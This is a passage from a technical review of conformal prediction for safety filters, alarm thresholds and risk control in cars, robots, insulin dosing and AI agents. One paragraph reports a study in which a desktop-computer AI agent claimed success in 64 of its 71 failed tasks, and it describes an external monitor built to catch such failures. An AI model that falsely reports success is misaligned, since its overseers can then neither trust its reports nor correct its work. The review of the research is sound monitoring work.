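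The combined filter allows the ordinary action if any of the five lower bounds is positive. If none is, it uses the backup policy with the highest bound. It had two violations, compared with one for the best model and about four for the average model, so it mainly protects against relying on a bad model. In this experiment, though, the designer could have found the best model before any test drive by choosing the one with the smallest margin.

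Combining the models also weakens the guarantee. Each bound is too high in at most 6% of cases, but the filter uses the highest of five, which could be too high in up to 30% of cases. Tabbara and colleagues base their safety claim on a second stage, which tests the complete controller on new runs.

### A lower bound inside a planner

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, put the margin into a barrier constraint that a model predictive controller must satisfy at each planned step. Their barrier function h is the squared distance to an obstacle minus the squared collision distance. The constraint limits how fast h may shrink:

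F = h(next state) − (1 − γ) h(current state) ≥ 0.

They set γ = 0.9, so the robot may lose at most 90% of h in one step. The planner can compute F only for a robot without noise, and the real value F* will differ. In *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2024) subtracted a margin based on the absolute error |F* − F|. The 2026 controller replaces this with a quantile-based lower bound and requires that bound to be non-negative. It also adjusts α as it runs.

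They simulated a mobile robot and a planar quadrotor with α = 0.05, running each 100 times under uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and noise that switched randomly between the two. Without a margin, the robot never finished its task safely, and the quadrotor finished safely in 40% to 45% of runs. With either margin, both finished safely in every run. The table gives the smallest value of h across each set of 100 runs, where a negative value means a collision.

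| System and noise | No margin | Absolute-error margin | Quantile-based margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, uniform | −0.026 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| Robot, Gaussian | −0.128 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| Robot, switching | −0.088 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Quadrotor, uniform | −0.056 | 0.102 | 0.054 |
| Quadrotor, Gaussian | −0.054 | 0.086 | 0.057 |
| Quadrotor, switching | −0.048 | 0.104 | 0.042 |

Zhou and colleagues count the closer approach as an advantage, since the controller avoids collisions while keeping less unnecessary distance from the obstacle. They don't report travel times or path lengths, so it is hard to know how much this helps. For the robot, h = 0.006 is a clearance of 0.3% of the obstacle's radius, while the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 2% of the radius per step in each direction. Such a small clearance leaves little margin for anything the simulation omits.

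The score takes the larger of two errors, one at each end of the interval, but only the lower end constrains the robot. If F* lies above the upper end, the robot is safer than predicted, but the case still counts as a miss. This probably wastes part of the 5%. Suppose F* − F has a standard normal distribution and the interval starts from its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. The lower bound is then F − 1.96, and half of the misses are harmless.

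The published formulas give a different result because they use quantiles of the *absolute* error, which is never negative. This puts both ends of the uncorrected interval above the prediction, at F + 0.03 and F + 2.24 for the same normal errors, so almost every large score comes from the lower end. The correction is about 1.68, and the lower bound becomes F − 1.64, the same as with a one-sided score. Fewer than one case in ten thousand is a harmless miss.

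So for symmetric errors, the method wastes almost none of its allowed misses on harmless errors, apparently by accident. Its margin is 16% smaller than the absolute-error margin, which may partly explain why the robot passed closer to the obstacle. With a long exponential tail of harmless errors, as in the braking example, nearly a fifth of the misses would be harmless. These calculations leave out the online adjustment of α, which also counts misses at both ends. A single lower quantile with a signed score would be simpler and would not count harmless errors as misses.

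Even if the 5% is correct, it is a long-run average rate for one-step conditions, not a collision rate. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, for a similar filter, that an error beyond the margin matters only on steps where the constraint has little surplus. When the robot is far from the obstacle, the error can exceed the margin many times without harm.

### Filtering insulin doses

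*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) applies a calibrated filter to insulin doses. Every three minutes, a learned policy proposes a dose between 0 and 3 units, and a neural network forecasts the patient's glucose over the next 30 minutes if the dose is given. From this forecast, the filter computes an average glucose level, weighted toward the near future, and an average slope. It uses quantiles of past forecast errors to require that both stay above set limits with probability at least 1 − α. If the dose fails this test, the filter searches by bisection between zero and the proposed dose for the largest one that passes, and gives no insulin if none does.

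Repeated halving finds the largest safe dose only if the forecast gets steadily lower as the dose increases, which isn't guaranteed with a neural network. Searching for a dose that passes also favours doses whose forecasts happen to be too high, so past errors may understate the error for the chosen dose.

The controller bypasses the forecast test when glucose is high and rising. Withholding insulin then is also harmful, which is a reason for the bypass. But a controller is also likely to propose large doses at that point, and insulin keeps acting long after the 30-minute forecast ends. Doses given during a bypass have no calibrated protection against a later low. The only remaining protection is a set of fixed rules: glucose and trend thresholds, a cap on the insulin still active in the body, and a late-night cap.

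Glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 83.8% of the time and below 70 for 8.8%, averaged over six virtual adults and 14 simulated days. The figures for a conventional feedback controller were 77.6% and 21.8%. A fixed meal-dose rule caused no lows but kept glucose in range only 15% of the time. The 87.9% in range reported in Liu and colleagues' abstract matches the average of only three of the six patients.

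This is a large improvement over the feedback controller, but 8.8% is still more than two hours a day. Liu and colleagues don't report the value of α, how often the controller bypassed the test, or results without the filter. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the calibrated margin.

### When no good action is left

Subtracting a margin can leave the controller with no permitted action. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², so it needs 39.1 m to stop. If the estimated gap is 40 m and the margin is 1.4 m, the controller must treat the gap as 38.6 m, and no available braking force satisfies the constraint. The car should still brake as hard as possible, but a solver with a hard constraint has no solution to return. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes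 this failure in barrier filters, and *V-OCBF* (2025) traces it to guarantees that assume unlimited actuators.

The usual remedy is slack, an amount by which the controller may violate the constraint in exchange for a large penalty. The solver then always has an answer, but the barrier guarantee applies only while the slack is zero. With a squared penalty, the solver generally leaves a little slack whenever the constraint is active, even if a fully safe action exists. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* proves that a steep enough linear penalty keeps the slack at zero whenever a safe action exists. The paper also compares the margin with the change in the barrier value that the actuators can produce in one step. If that change is less than twice the margin, the filter may often need slack. A designer can check this before training the controller.

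Planning ahead makes the problem worse, because predictions of a moving obstacle become less certain with time. In *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, the calibrated region around an obstacle grows at each planned step, so the constraint can tighten even if the robot does not plan to move closer. The planner uses slack and reports how often the slack was needed. If the solver fails to converge, the robot keeps its previous plan, which met the constraints for an older prediction but may not meet them for the current one.

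A backup policy always supplies an action, but the action may be unsafe, as happened with model 2 on the highway. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) allows for this and addresses only when to switch to the safest policy available. For the braking car, full braking is a much simpler backup than a learned policy, and engineers can test it on a track, but it does not protect the car behind.

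Finally, a margin can be so wide that the controller stops working. In what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the predicted paths of other agents, with their margins, block every route, and the robot slows down or stops. Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023) report in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* that calibrated margins need not have this effect. In a collision-avoidance simulator, their filter reduced collisions by 80% for one learned controller and reduced the number of runs that timed out by 67% for a more cautious one. However, the filter is itself a neural network, trained with penalties for entering the margins, so it can't guarantee that the robot will stay out of them in use.

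The margin also depends on how long the guarantee has to last. To cover a whole run, Strawn and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps. A permitted failure probability of 5% over 200 steps leaves 0.025% for each step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration cases. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the calibration sets for all its control tasks were too small for such a guarantee, so the margin would have to be infinite.

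## Setting an alarm threshold from few dangerous examples

An alarm that warns the driver or switches the car to full braking should rarely fail to go off before a collision. To limit the fraction of dangerous cases the alarm misses, the designer calibrates its threshold using only dangerous cases.

Suppose a network predicts the smallest clearance the car will have over the next few seconds if nobody intervenes.

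1. Keep only the n calibration cases that turned out dangerous, for example those in which the clearance fell below 1 m.
2. Sort the network's predictions for these cases from largest to smallest. The largest are the most misleading, because the network expected plenty of room and there was almost none.
3. Compute k = ⌊α(n+1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and use the kth largest prediction as the threshold.
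4. Stay silent only if a new prediction is above the threshold.

With 39 dangerous cases and α = 0.05, k is 2. If the two largest predictions were 6.0 m and 4.2 m, the car warns whenever the network predicts 4.2 m or less. A new dangerous case that is exchangeable with the 39 is equally likely to take any of the 40 positions in the ranking of predictions, and the alarm misses it only if it ranks in the top two. The miss rate is therefore 2/40, or 5%.

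The alarm can be used without knowing whether a new case is dangerous, because the guarantee covers only dangerous cases. Safe cases don't affect the threshold, so a team can seek out near misses without worrying about collecting too many. Danger is defined by what would happen if nobody intervenes. When a driver brakes hard and avoids a collision, the recording shows a safe outcome even though the situation called for a warning. A calibration set of recorded collisions would mostly contain dangers that drivers failed to notice.

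### What a poor predictor costs

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed this method for warning systems in robotics. They compute a safety score f(Z) from the true future Z, such as the distance to the nearest car, and call a situation unsafe if the score is below a limit f₀. The warning system w sees only a predicted future Y. They call it ε-safe if

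P(w(Y) = 1 | f(Z) < f₀) ≥ 1 − ε,

where w(Y) = 1 means a warning and ε plays the role of α. A system that always warns meets this definition, so they also report the false alarm rate, the share of safe situations that trigger a warning.

Their algorithm applies a second score, g(Y), to the predicted future. It counts the unsafe calibration cases with a lower g than the new case, breaking ties at random. It then adds one to the count, divides by n+1, and warns if the result is at most 1 − ε. To allow for rounding, a designer who wants a miss rate of at most ε* runs the algorithm with ε = ε* − 1/(n+1).

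Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving data from nuScenes (952 scenes of 20 seconds) and Lyft (about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds). An existing network, Trajectron++, predicted the paths of other road users. A case counted as unsafe if another road user came close, by a measure that gives more weight to those straight ahead. Because trajectories from the same scene depend on each other, they drew only one from each scene. This left 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound, and the false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. Predicting a close approach is probably much easier than predicting a crash.

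In the second experiment by Luo and colleagues, a network rated a robot's attempts to grasp synthetic objects, and the alarm had to flag the attempts that would fail. With a 5% target, it missed 5% of the failures and flagged 11% of the successful grasps. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of the failures and flagged 4% of the successful grasps. When the researchers mixed random noise into the network's ratings, the miss rate stayed within the bound but false alarms increased. With pure noise, the system flagged 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. This follows from the ranking argument, because random ratings trigger the alarm equally often in safe and dangerous cases, so an alarm that flags 95% of the failures also flags 95% of the successful grasps.

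Without calibration, the same threshold can give very different miss rates on different detectors. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compared two public image detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.5. One missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. Thresholds calibrated on images with fire or smoke brought both miss rates just below a 5% target, with false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of images without either, depending on the detector and the scoring rule. At a 1% target, false alarms rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%. The detector found nothing in some images with fire or smoke, so only an alarm that always sounds would catch them.

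The guarantee also holds only on average over all dangerous cases. At the 5% target, Sandireddy's alarms caught only about 91% to 92% of the images that showed smoke without fire, and higher rates on easier images raised the average. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the smoke-only images may matter most.

Predicting collisions from a camera image is harder still. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed two small open models a simulated road scene with the car's planned path drawn on it, and asked whether the plan was safe. On their own, the models flagged 4.6% and 39.1% of the plans that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds. The researchers then calibrated safe and unsafe cases separately, and gave more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the new one. With a 10% miss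 target, the alarms caught 89.6% and 88.4% of the collisions, but they also flagged 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe plans, which is probably too many for a usable car if it brakes at every alarm.

When Marques and colleagues used one threshold for all unsafe cases, as in the procedure above, the alarms caught only 77.5% and 80.5% of them. They acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold in this experiment. The test scenarios were new. Video frames from one scenario also resemble each other, so the 856 unsafe frames used for the final calibration step carried much less information than 856 separate events would have.

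### Whether 30 dangerous examples are enough

Luo and colleagues suggest using about 1.5/ε − 1 unsafe examples, which is 29, or about 30, for a 5% target. (They write "false positive rate" where they give this figure, but the formula limits missed dangers.) With 30 examples, k is 1, so the alarm stays silent only if the new case looks safer than all 30. The average miss rate is then 1/31, or 3.2%, which is below 5%, so their claim is correct on average.

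However, this is only an average, and the miss rate varies between calibration sets, following the Beta distribution described earlier. The alarm's miss rate exceeds 5% exactly when none of the 30 examples comes from the most misleading 5% of dangerous cases. If the examples are independent, the probability of this is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so about one in five alarms calibrated on 30 examples would miss more than 5% of dangers.

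Luo and colleagues are aware that 30 successes cannot establish a 5% miss rate with high confidence, and they present the average guarantee as a different and cheaper kind of assurance. But they overstate how much cheaper it is. To estimate the cost of high confidence, they use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average can be from the true one. For a fixed alarm that misses none of n dangerous cases, it requires

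n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 600 cases, as with Vovk's cruder formula. Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when the error rate is close to zero, and the exact binomial calculation again needs only 59. If the true miss rate were ε, the chance of seeing no miss in n cases would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, and this falls to δ or below once

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

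By the exact formula, the number of cases needed for high confidence grows with 1/ε when the target ε is small, as it does for the average guarantee, so 95% confidence requires about three times as many cases as the average guarantee at every target. Luo and colleagues conclude instead that the number must grow with 1/ε² for high confidence.

| Miss rate target | Average guarantee | 95% confidence, exact | 95% confidence, Hoeffding |
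|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

The exact figures still apply if the designer uses the same cases to set the threshold, placing it at the score of the most misleading one. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the same formula for the minimum sample size an algorithm needs when it chooses a threshold by ranking one class's scores. Thirty dangerous examples are therefore enough for a 10% target at 95% confidence, but not for a 5% target.

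Even 59 dangerous examples can be hard to find. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a medical dataset with only 31 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer. The paper avoids the minimum sample size by assuming a particular statistical model of the data, so its guarantee is not distribution-free.

With few dangerous examples, a strict limit on missed dangers forces many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that an alarm based only on ranks, with n dangerous examples and a target miss rate of ε, must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n+1)ε. For 30 examples and a 1% target, this is 69%. An alarm that stays silent only when a case ranks as safer than all 30 examples would still miss 3.2% of dangers. To reduce that to 1%, it would also have to sound at random in about 69% of those cases, including the safe ones.

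Simulation can supply dangerous examples that nobody would want to collect in reality. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed an alarm for pilots who test aircraft with partly unknown dynamics. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until 50 runs had exceeded a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g. The alarm predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and checks whether that state is closer to past unsafe states or to safe ones. A technique from *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) let them use all 50 runs for both this comparison and the calibration.

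When the calibration was repeated with ten sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested on 500 simulated flights, the average miss rate stayed below the target. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft's parameters come from the simulated distribution. Also, a person takes about 0.25 seconds to react to any signal, so a warning of that length leaves a pilot almost no time to correct the aircraft.

### One driver and a fleet

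Luo and colleagues argue that the value of the average guarantee depends on who relies on it. Most drivers will face at most one collision, so whether one missed warning makes another more likely hardly matters to them, but it matters a great deal to a company with a large fleet. If the company's cars meet 1,000 dangerous situations a year, a 5% miss rate means 50 missed warnings on average, and these could all come in one week of fog.

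The calibration set is another reason for the difference. A driver who knows nothing else about the alarm can reasonably rely on the 3.2%, which is an average over lucky and unlucky calibration sets. A manufacturer's whole fleet shares one threshold, so the manufacturer should use the table's exact high-confidence column.

To see whether failures cluster in practice, Luo and colleagues measured how much the miss rate varied across their 100 splits of the Lyft data. For a 4% target, the variance was 0.0019, which they consider low, but the standard deviation was 4.4 percentage points, more than the target. Independent failures would produce a similar spread with about 50 dangerous cases for calibration and 50 for testing, so the spread is not evidence of clustering. But the experiment could hardly have detected clustering, because it used one trajectory per scene and shuffled the scenes before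 each split. For example, it would not have revealed a cluster of failures caused by fog that affected every car in a city on the same morning.

### Alarms calibrated on successful runs

False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one approach in a hundred is dangerous, and an alarm has the same error rates as in the grasping experiment, missing 5% of dangers and going off in 11% of safe cases. In 10,000 approaches, it would give 95 justified warnings and 1,089 needless ones, so drivers might soon ignore it.

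Most recent failure detectors for robots therefore limit false alarms instead. Their designers collect successful runs, record the highest failure score in each, and set the threshold near the top of these maxima. A new successful run triggers the alarm with probability at most α. For example, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs with α = 0.05, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. The sample-size arithmetic is the same as for missed dangers. Averaged over possible sets of 19 runs, the false alarm rate is at most 5%, but any one such detector has a 38% chance of a rate above 5%.

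This calibration doesn't limit missed failures, since a detector that never sounds has no false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this limitation and explains that guaranteeing detection would require failure data or assumptions about the failures. But successful runs are easier to collect than failed ones, and FAIL-Detect, which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), uses only successful runs for both training and calibration. Its best versions had a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm, of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean catching only 57% of failures.

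*SAFE* (2025) monitors vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learns from both failed and successful runs but calibrates its threshold only on successes, so it bounds false alarms and not missed failures, although it notes in an appendix that a missed failure can be much more catastrophic. On tasks that were not in the calibration data, the false alarm rate exceeded the target in three of five benchmarks. The real-robot experiments included 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, which could have been used to bound missed failures, but that bound would have had the same problem on new tasks.

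*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), also for vision-language-action models, bounds false alarms too, as do *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026). *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) instead calibrates on demonstrations that contain the event of interest. It guarantees that the monitor detects every occurrence in a new demonstration with probability at least 1 − α, so it bounds missed dangers when the event is a hazard.

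Detectors for language-model agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as clicks or commands, also mostly bound false alarms. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) turn the scores another model gives each step into an alarm whose false alarm rate is below α with a chosen confidence. They mention in a footnote that swapping the roles of successful and failed runs would bound missed failures instead, and leave the choice to the user.

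Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, studied an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures, so its own reports were of little use as an alarm. They built an external monitor that tracks signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and phrases like "going in circles", and calibrated it on successful runs to keep false alarms below 10% with 95% confidence. The monitor caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs.

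By the table above, 71 failures would be enough to certify a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, provided the threshold was low enough to catch all 71. But with false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor caught none of the failures in document editing and media playback, where the agent typically finished quickly and without visible trouble. Raising the limit to 20% increased the overall share caught only to 60.6%. A threshold that caught every failure would probably also flag a large share of the successful runs, and flagging fewer of them would take a better score.

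## Limiting expected cost instead of the number of misses

Limiting the miss rate gives a touched bumper and a motorway crash the same weight. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended split conformal prediction so that a designer can instead limit the risk, which is the expected value of a loss that weighs severe errors more than mild ones.

Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss in calibration case i if the car uses the margin λ, and let α now stand for the largest acceptable risk. The method requires three things of the loss:

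- In each case, it never rises as the margin grows.
- It never exceeds a known maximum, B.
- At the largest available margin, it is at most α in every case.

The last condition guarantees a safe fallback, such as a margin so large that the car never sets off. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which uses the method to build controllers from written requirements, needs the same condition.

The designer then takes the smallest margin for which

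n/(n+1) × (average calibration loss) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

or the largest available margin if none qualifies. The second term counts the new case as if it were the worst possible accident.

Suppose the loss is 0.1 for each metre by which an overestimate of the gap exceeds the margin, up to a maximum of B = 1. With 199 calibration cases and a risk limit of 0.02, the calibration losses can total at most 200 × 0.02 − 1 = 3, an average of about 0.015. If the six largest overestimates were 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 15 m, a margin of 2 m would leave losses of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 1. These add up to 3, and any smaller margin would give a larger total, so the margin is 2 m.

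A 2% limit on the miss rate would require a margin equal to the 196th smallest score, which is 5 m. Limiting the expected loss allows a smaller margin, with five misses among the 199 cases instead of three, because two of the five count as mild under the loss function.

### Why the expected loss stays below the limit

The proof compares the chosen margin with one that the designer could compute only by knowing the new case.

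1. Let λ′ be the smallest margin for which the average loss over all n+1 cases, the new one included, is at most α. It doesn't depend on the order of the cases.
2. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n+1. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore their average loss, which is at most α.
3. The actual rule replaces the new case's unknown loss with B, which is at least as large. This makes the condition harder to meet, so the chosen margin is at least λ′.
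4. A larger margin never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen margin is also at most α.

If the cases are independent, and the losses are non-negative and don't tend to jump at the same margin, the expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n+1). In the example this lower bound is 0.01, so the expected loss could be as low as half the limit the designer set.

Ordinary coverage is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The condition then requires the number of scores above the margin, plus one, to be at most α(n+1). So at least (n+1)(1−α) scores must be at or below the margin, and the smallest such margin is the score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, as before.

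### How the worst accident determines the amount of data

Even if every calibration loss is zero, the term B/(n+1) remains. A usable margin therefore generally requires

n ≥ B/α − 1.

If the worst accident costs 1,000 units and the limit is 0.5 units per approach, the designer needs at least 1,999 calibration cases. With exactly 1,999, every calibration loss must be zero. With 3,999, the losses may add up to 1,000 units, which is one worst accident or 1,000 one-unit bumps. Doubling the cost of the worst accident roughly doubles the minimum number of cases, even if no such accident occurs in the data.

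The proof requires B to be at least as large as any possible loss, and calibration data alone can't establish such a bound. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) sets B to 95% of the largest calibration loss and reports that 80% gives similar results. Both values are below a loss that has already occurred, so the proof no longer applies. This may be acceptable for simulated atoms, but it would be dangerous for the car. A team whose worst calibration loss was 10 units could set B = 10 and conclude that 19 cases were enough.

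A safer way to reduce the data needed is to replace B with the largest possible loss at each margin. Bai and Ramdas (2026) credit this idea to Yeh and colleagues (2025) in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*. If physics guarantees that a car with a 20 m margin has slowed enough that no crash can cause a loss of more than 200 units, that margin needs only 399 cases.

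Bai and Ramdas reduce the remaining waste. Their test leaves out each of n+1 cases in turn, calibrates the rule on the rest, and adds up the losses on the cases left out. They prove that the rule controls the risk for all exchangeable data if and only if this total never exceeds (n+1)α for any n+1 cases. The standard rule usually leaves part of that allowance unused, and their method uses it to lower the margin. In an image classification task with 50 calibration images and a limit of 15%, the average loss rose from 14.21% to 14.95%, and the average prediction set shrank from 10.77 labels to 8.92. The computation has to consider every possible new case, which is harder for traffic than for a fixed list of labels.

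### When a wider margin can also do harm

A wider margin prevents collisions with the vehicle ahead, but it also makes the car brake earlier and perhaps harder, so the car behind may hit it. If the loss includes both kinds of harm, the loss can fall and then rise as the margin grows.

This breaks the last step of the proof, because a margin larger than λ′ may now have a higher cost. It can also remove the safe fallback, because a moving car that treats every gap as zero brakes as hard as it can in every approach, which is unsafe in traffic.

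Angelopoulos and colleagues show how badly the method can then fail. Suppose there are N candidate margins with a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently for every margin and every case, plus one final margin with no loss. All N margins are equally bad, but each has some small probability q of looking good in the calibration data by luck. The rule takes the first margin that looks good, so the expected loss is

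p(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ).

With 19 cases, α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, a margin looks good if it has at most one loss, which happens with probability q ≈ 0.00004. The expected loss is 0.2% with 100 candidate margins, 16% with 10,000 and 49% with 100,000. Moving p close to 1 and adding enough margins can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum.

The example is artificial, because margins of 2.00 m and 2.01 m have almost the same consequences in a real car. But the cause of the failure is realistic. A rule that searches many settings for one that meets a limit favours settings that did well in calibration by chance.

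### Three repairs and what they cost

The oldest fix, from the 2022 paper, replaces each case's loss at a margin with its largest loss at that margin or any wider one. This running worst case never rises as the margin widens, so the original guarantee applies and needs only exchangeability. However, harm that only a wide margin would cause also counts against narrower ones. If the widest margin has a loss of 0.05 in every approach because of harsh braking, the running worst case is at least 0.05 at every margin, and a limit of 0.02 cannot be met. The designer has to exclude such wide margins beforehand. Applying the running worst case to the average loss is less strict, but the paper proves the guarantee for that version only in the limit of large samples.

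Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, leave the loss alone and calculate how much luck can matter. For m candidate margins and independent cases, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

D = B √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m))),

provided that the expected loss at the last margin is at most α. To stay within α itself, the designer calibrates to α − D, and the last margin must meet this stricter limit too. With B = 1 and 100 margins, D is 0.056 for 1,000 cases and 0.018 for 10,000. The earlier limit of 0.02 would require about 7,900 cases before α − D was even positive. For the accident costing 1,000 units and the limit of 0.5, the number is about 12.7 million.

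This is partly because D depends only on the worst possible loss, not on how rarely it occurs. Aldirawi and colleagues also give a version based on the standard deviation of the losses. If the designer knew that the standard deviation was at most 22.4 units at every margin, as when a 1,000-unit crash happens once in 2,000 approaches, about 28,000 cases would bring the correction below 0.5. But designers rarely know this, and Aldirawi and colleagues warn that using an estimate from the data does not preserve the exact guarantee. They also prove that, for this selection rule, the excess must in general grow with √(ln m / n).

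The third repair uses the stability of the selection rule. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) compares the loss on a case when the actual rule is calibrated without it to the loss on the same case when a reference rule uses all n+1 cases. If the first loss exceeds the second by at most β on average, and the reference rule keeps the risk below α − β, then the actual rule keeps it below α. For losses that never rise with the margin, β is zero, which recovers the original theorem.

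The size of β depends on the shape of the cost curve. β is at most ℓ/(s(n+1)) if each case's loss changes by at most ℓ per metre of margin, the average loss falls by at least s per metre where it crosses the limit, and the average stays clearly above the limit at smaller margins. With ℓ = 0.1 and s = 0.01, this bound is 0.05 for 199 cases, which is too large for a limit of 0.02, but only 0.005 for 1,999 cases.

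A cost that falls and then rises as the margin grows can fit these conditions well. The smallest acceptable margin lies on the falling side of the curve, and every smaller margin is worse. But when the bottom of the curve is close to the limit, one more case can move the chosen margin a long way, because the slope there is almost flat. A loss that jumps from zero to its value for a crash also breaks the smoothness condition.

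Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration cases, the estimate was 0.006 for an image classifier that could decline to answer. With 500 cases, it was 0.00007 for the share of falsely marked pixels in images of polyps. The estimate has not yet been proven reliable. Resampling also can't reveal the effect of a severe accident that is missing from the calibration set, so small values from image tasks are weak evidence about crashes.

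Aldirawi and colleagues compared the repairs on synthetic data, with 10,000 calibration cases and a limit of 0.15. They also compared them on an object detector, with 2,500 calibration images and a limit of 0.33. The detector's loss combined missed objects with a penalty for too many detections.

| Method | Average loss, synthetic | Runs above the limit, synthetic | Runs above the limit, detector |
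|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.147 | 10.5% | 48% |
| Estimated stability | 0.144 | 3.2% | 45% |
| Running worst case of each loss | 0.142 | 0% | 2% |
| Running worst case of the average | 0.147 | 10.5% | 48% |
| Limit reduced by D | 0.128 | 0% | 1% |

The unrepaired rule's average loss was below the limit on the synthetic data and close to it for the detector, so the rule did not really fail in either experiment. A rule whose average loss equals the limit will exceed it in about half of all runs. The repairs that reduced the share of runs over the limit were stricter. With the detector, the running worst case kept 12.6 detections per image, compared with 8.7 for the reduced limit and 5.1 without a repair.

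The guarantee for the reduced limit probably didn't hold in the detector experiment. D was about 0.04, so the expected loss at the last setting had to be at most 0.29, but the measured loss was about 0.32. Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish this condition.

For the braking car, it may be simpler to limit the two kinds of harm separately. As the margin grows, the cost of front collisions falls and the cost of rear collisions rises. The designer can calibrate the smallest margin that keeps the front-collision cost below a limit α₁, then run the same procedure in the other direction to find the largest margin that keeps the rear-collision cost below α₂. If the smallest margin is no larger than the largest, the car uses the smallest. Otherwise, the team does not deploy the car. The expected total cost is then at most α₁ + α₂, with no correction for the number of margins.

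This works only if each cost moves in one direction in every case. That is plausible when a simulator replays recorded approaches, but less so when other drivers react to the car. For controllers in general, it may be impossible to arrange because many losses of practical interest have no tunable parameter (*Conformal Policy Control*, 2026).

### Confidence in the margin that is actually installed

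Like the coverage guarantee, the limit on risk holds on average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on software that outlines polyps, using the share of polyp pixels missed as the loss and setting a limit of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, although some of that spread comes from testing on only 781 images.

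*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) provides the stronger guarantee a fleet needs, one that holds for the installed margin with a stated confidence. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the expected loss at each margin, then chooses the smallest margin for which this bound and the bounds at all wider margins are below α. It requires that the expected loss not rise as the margin widens.

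Learn Then Test removes that requirement. For each candidate setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit, and keeps the setting only if the hypothesis is rejected after correcting for multiple tests. It also works when several settings must be chosen together. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for its single hallucination setting and Learn Then Test for the two settings that govern omissions.

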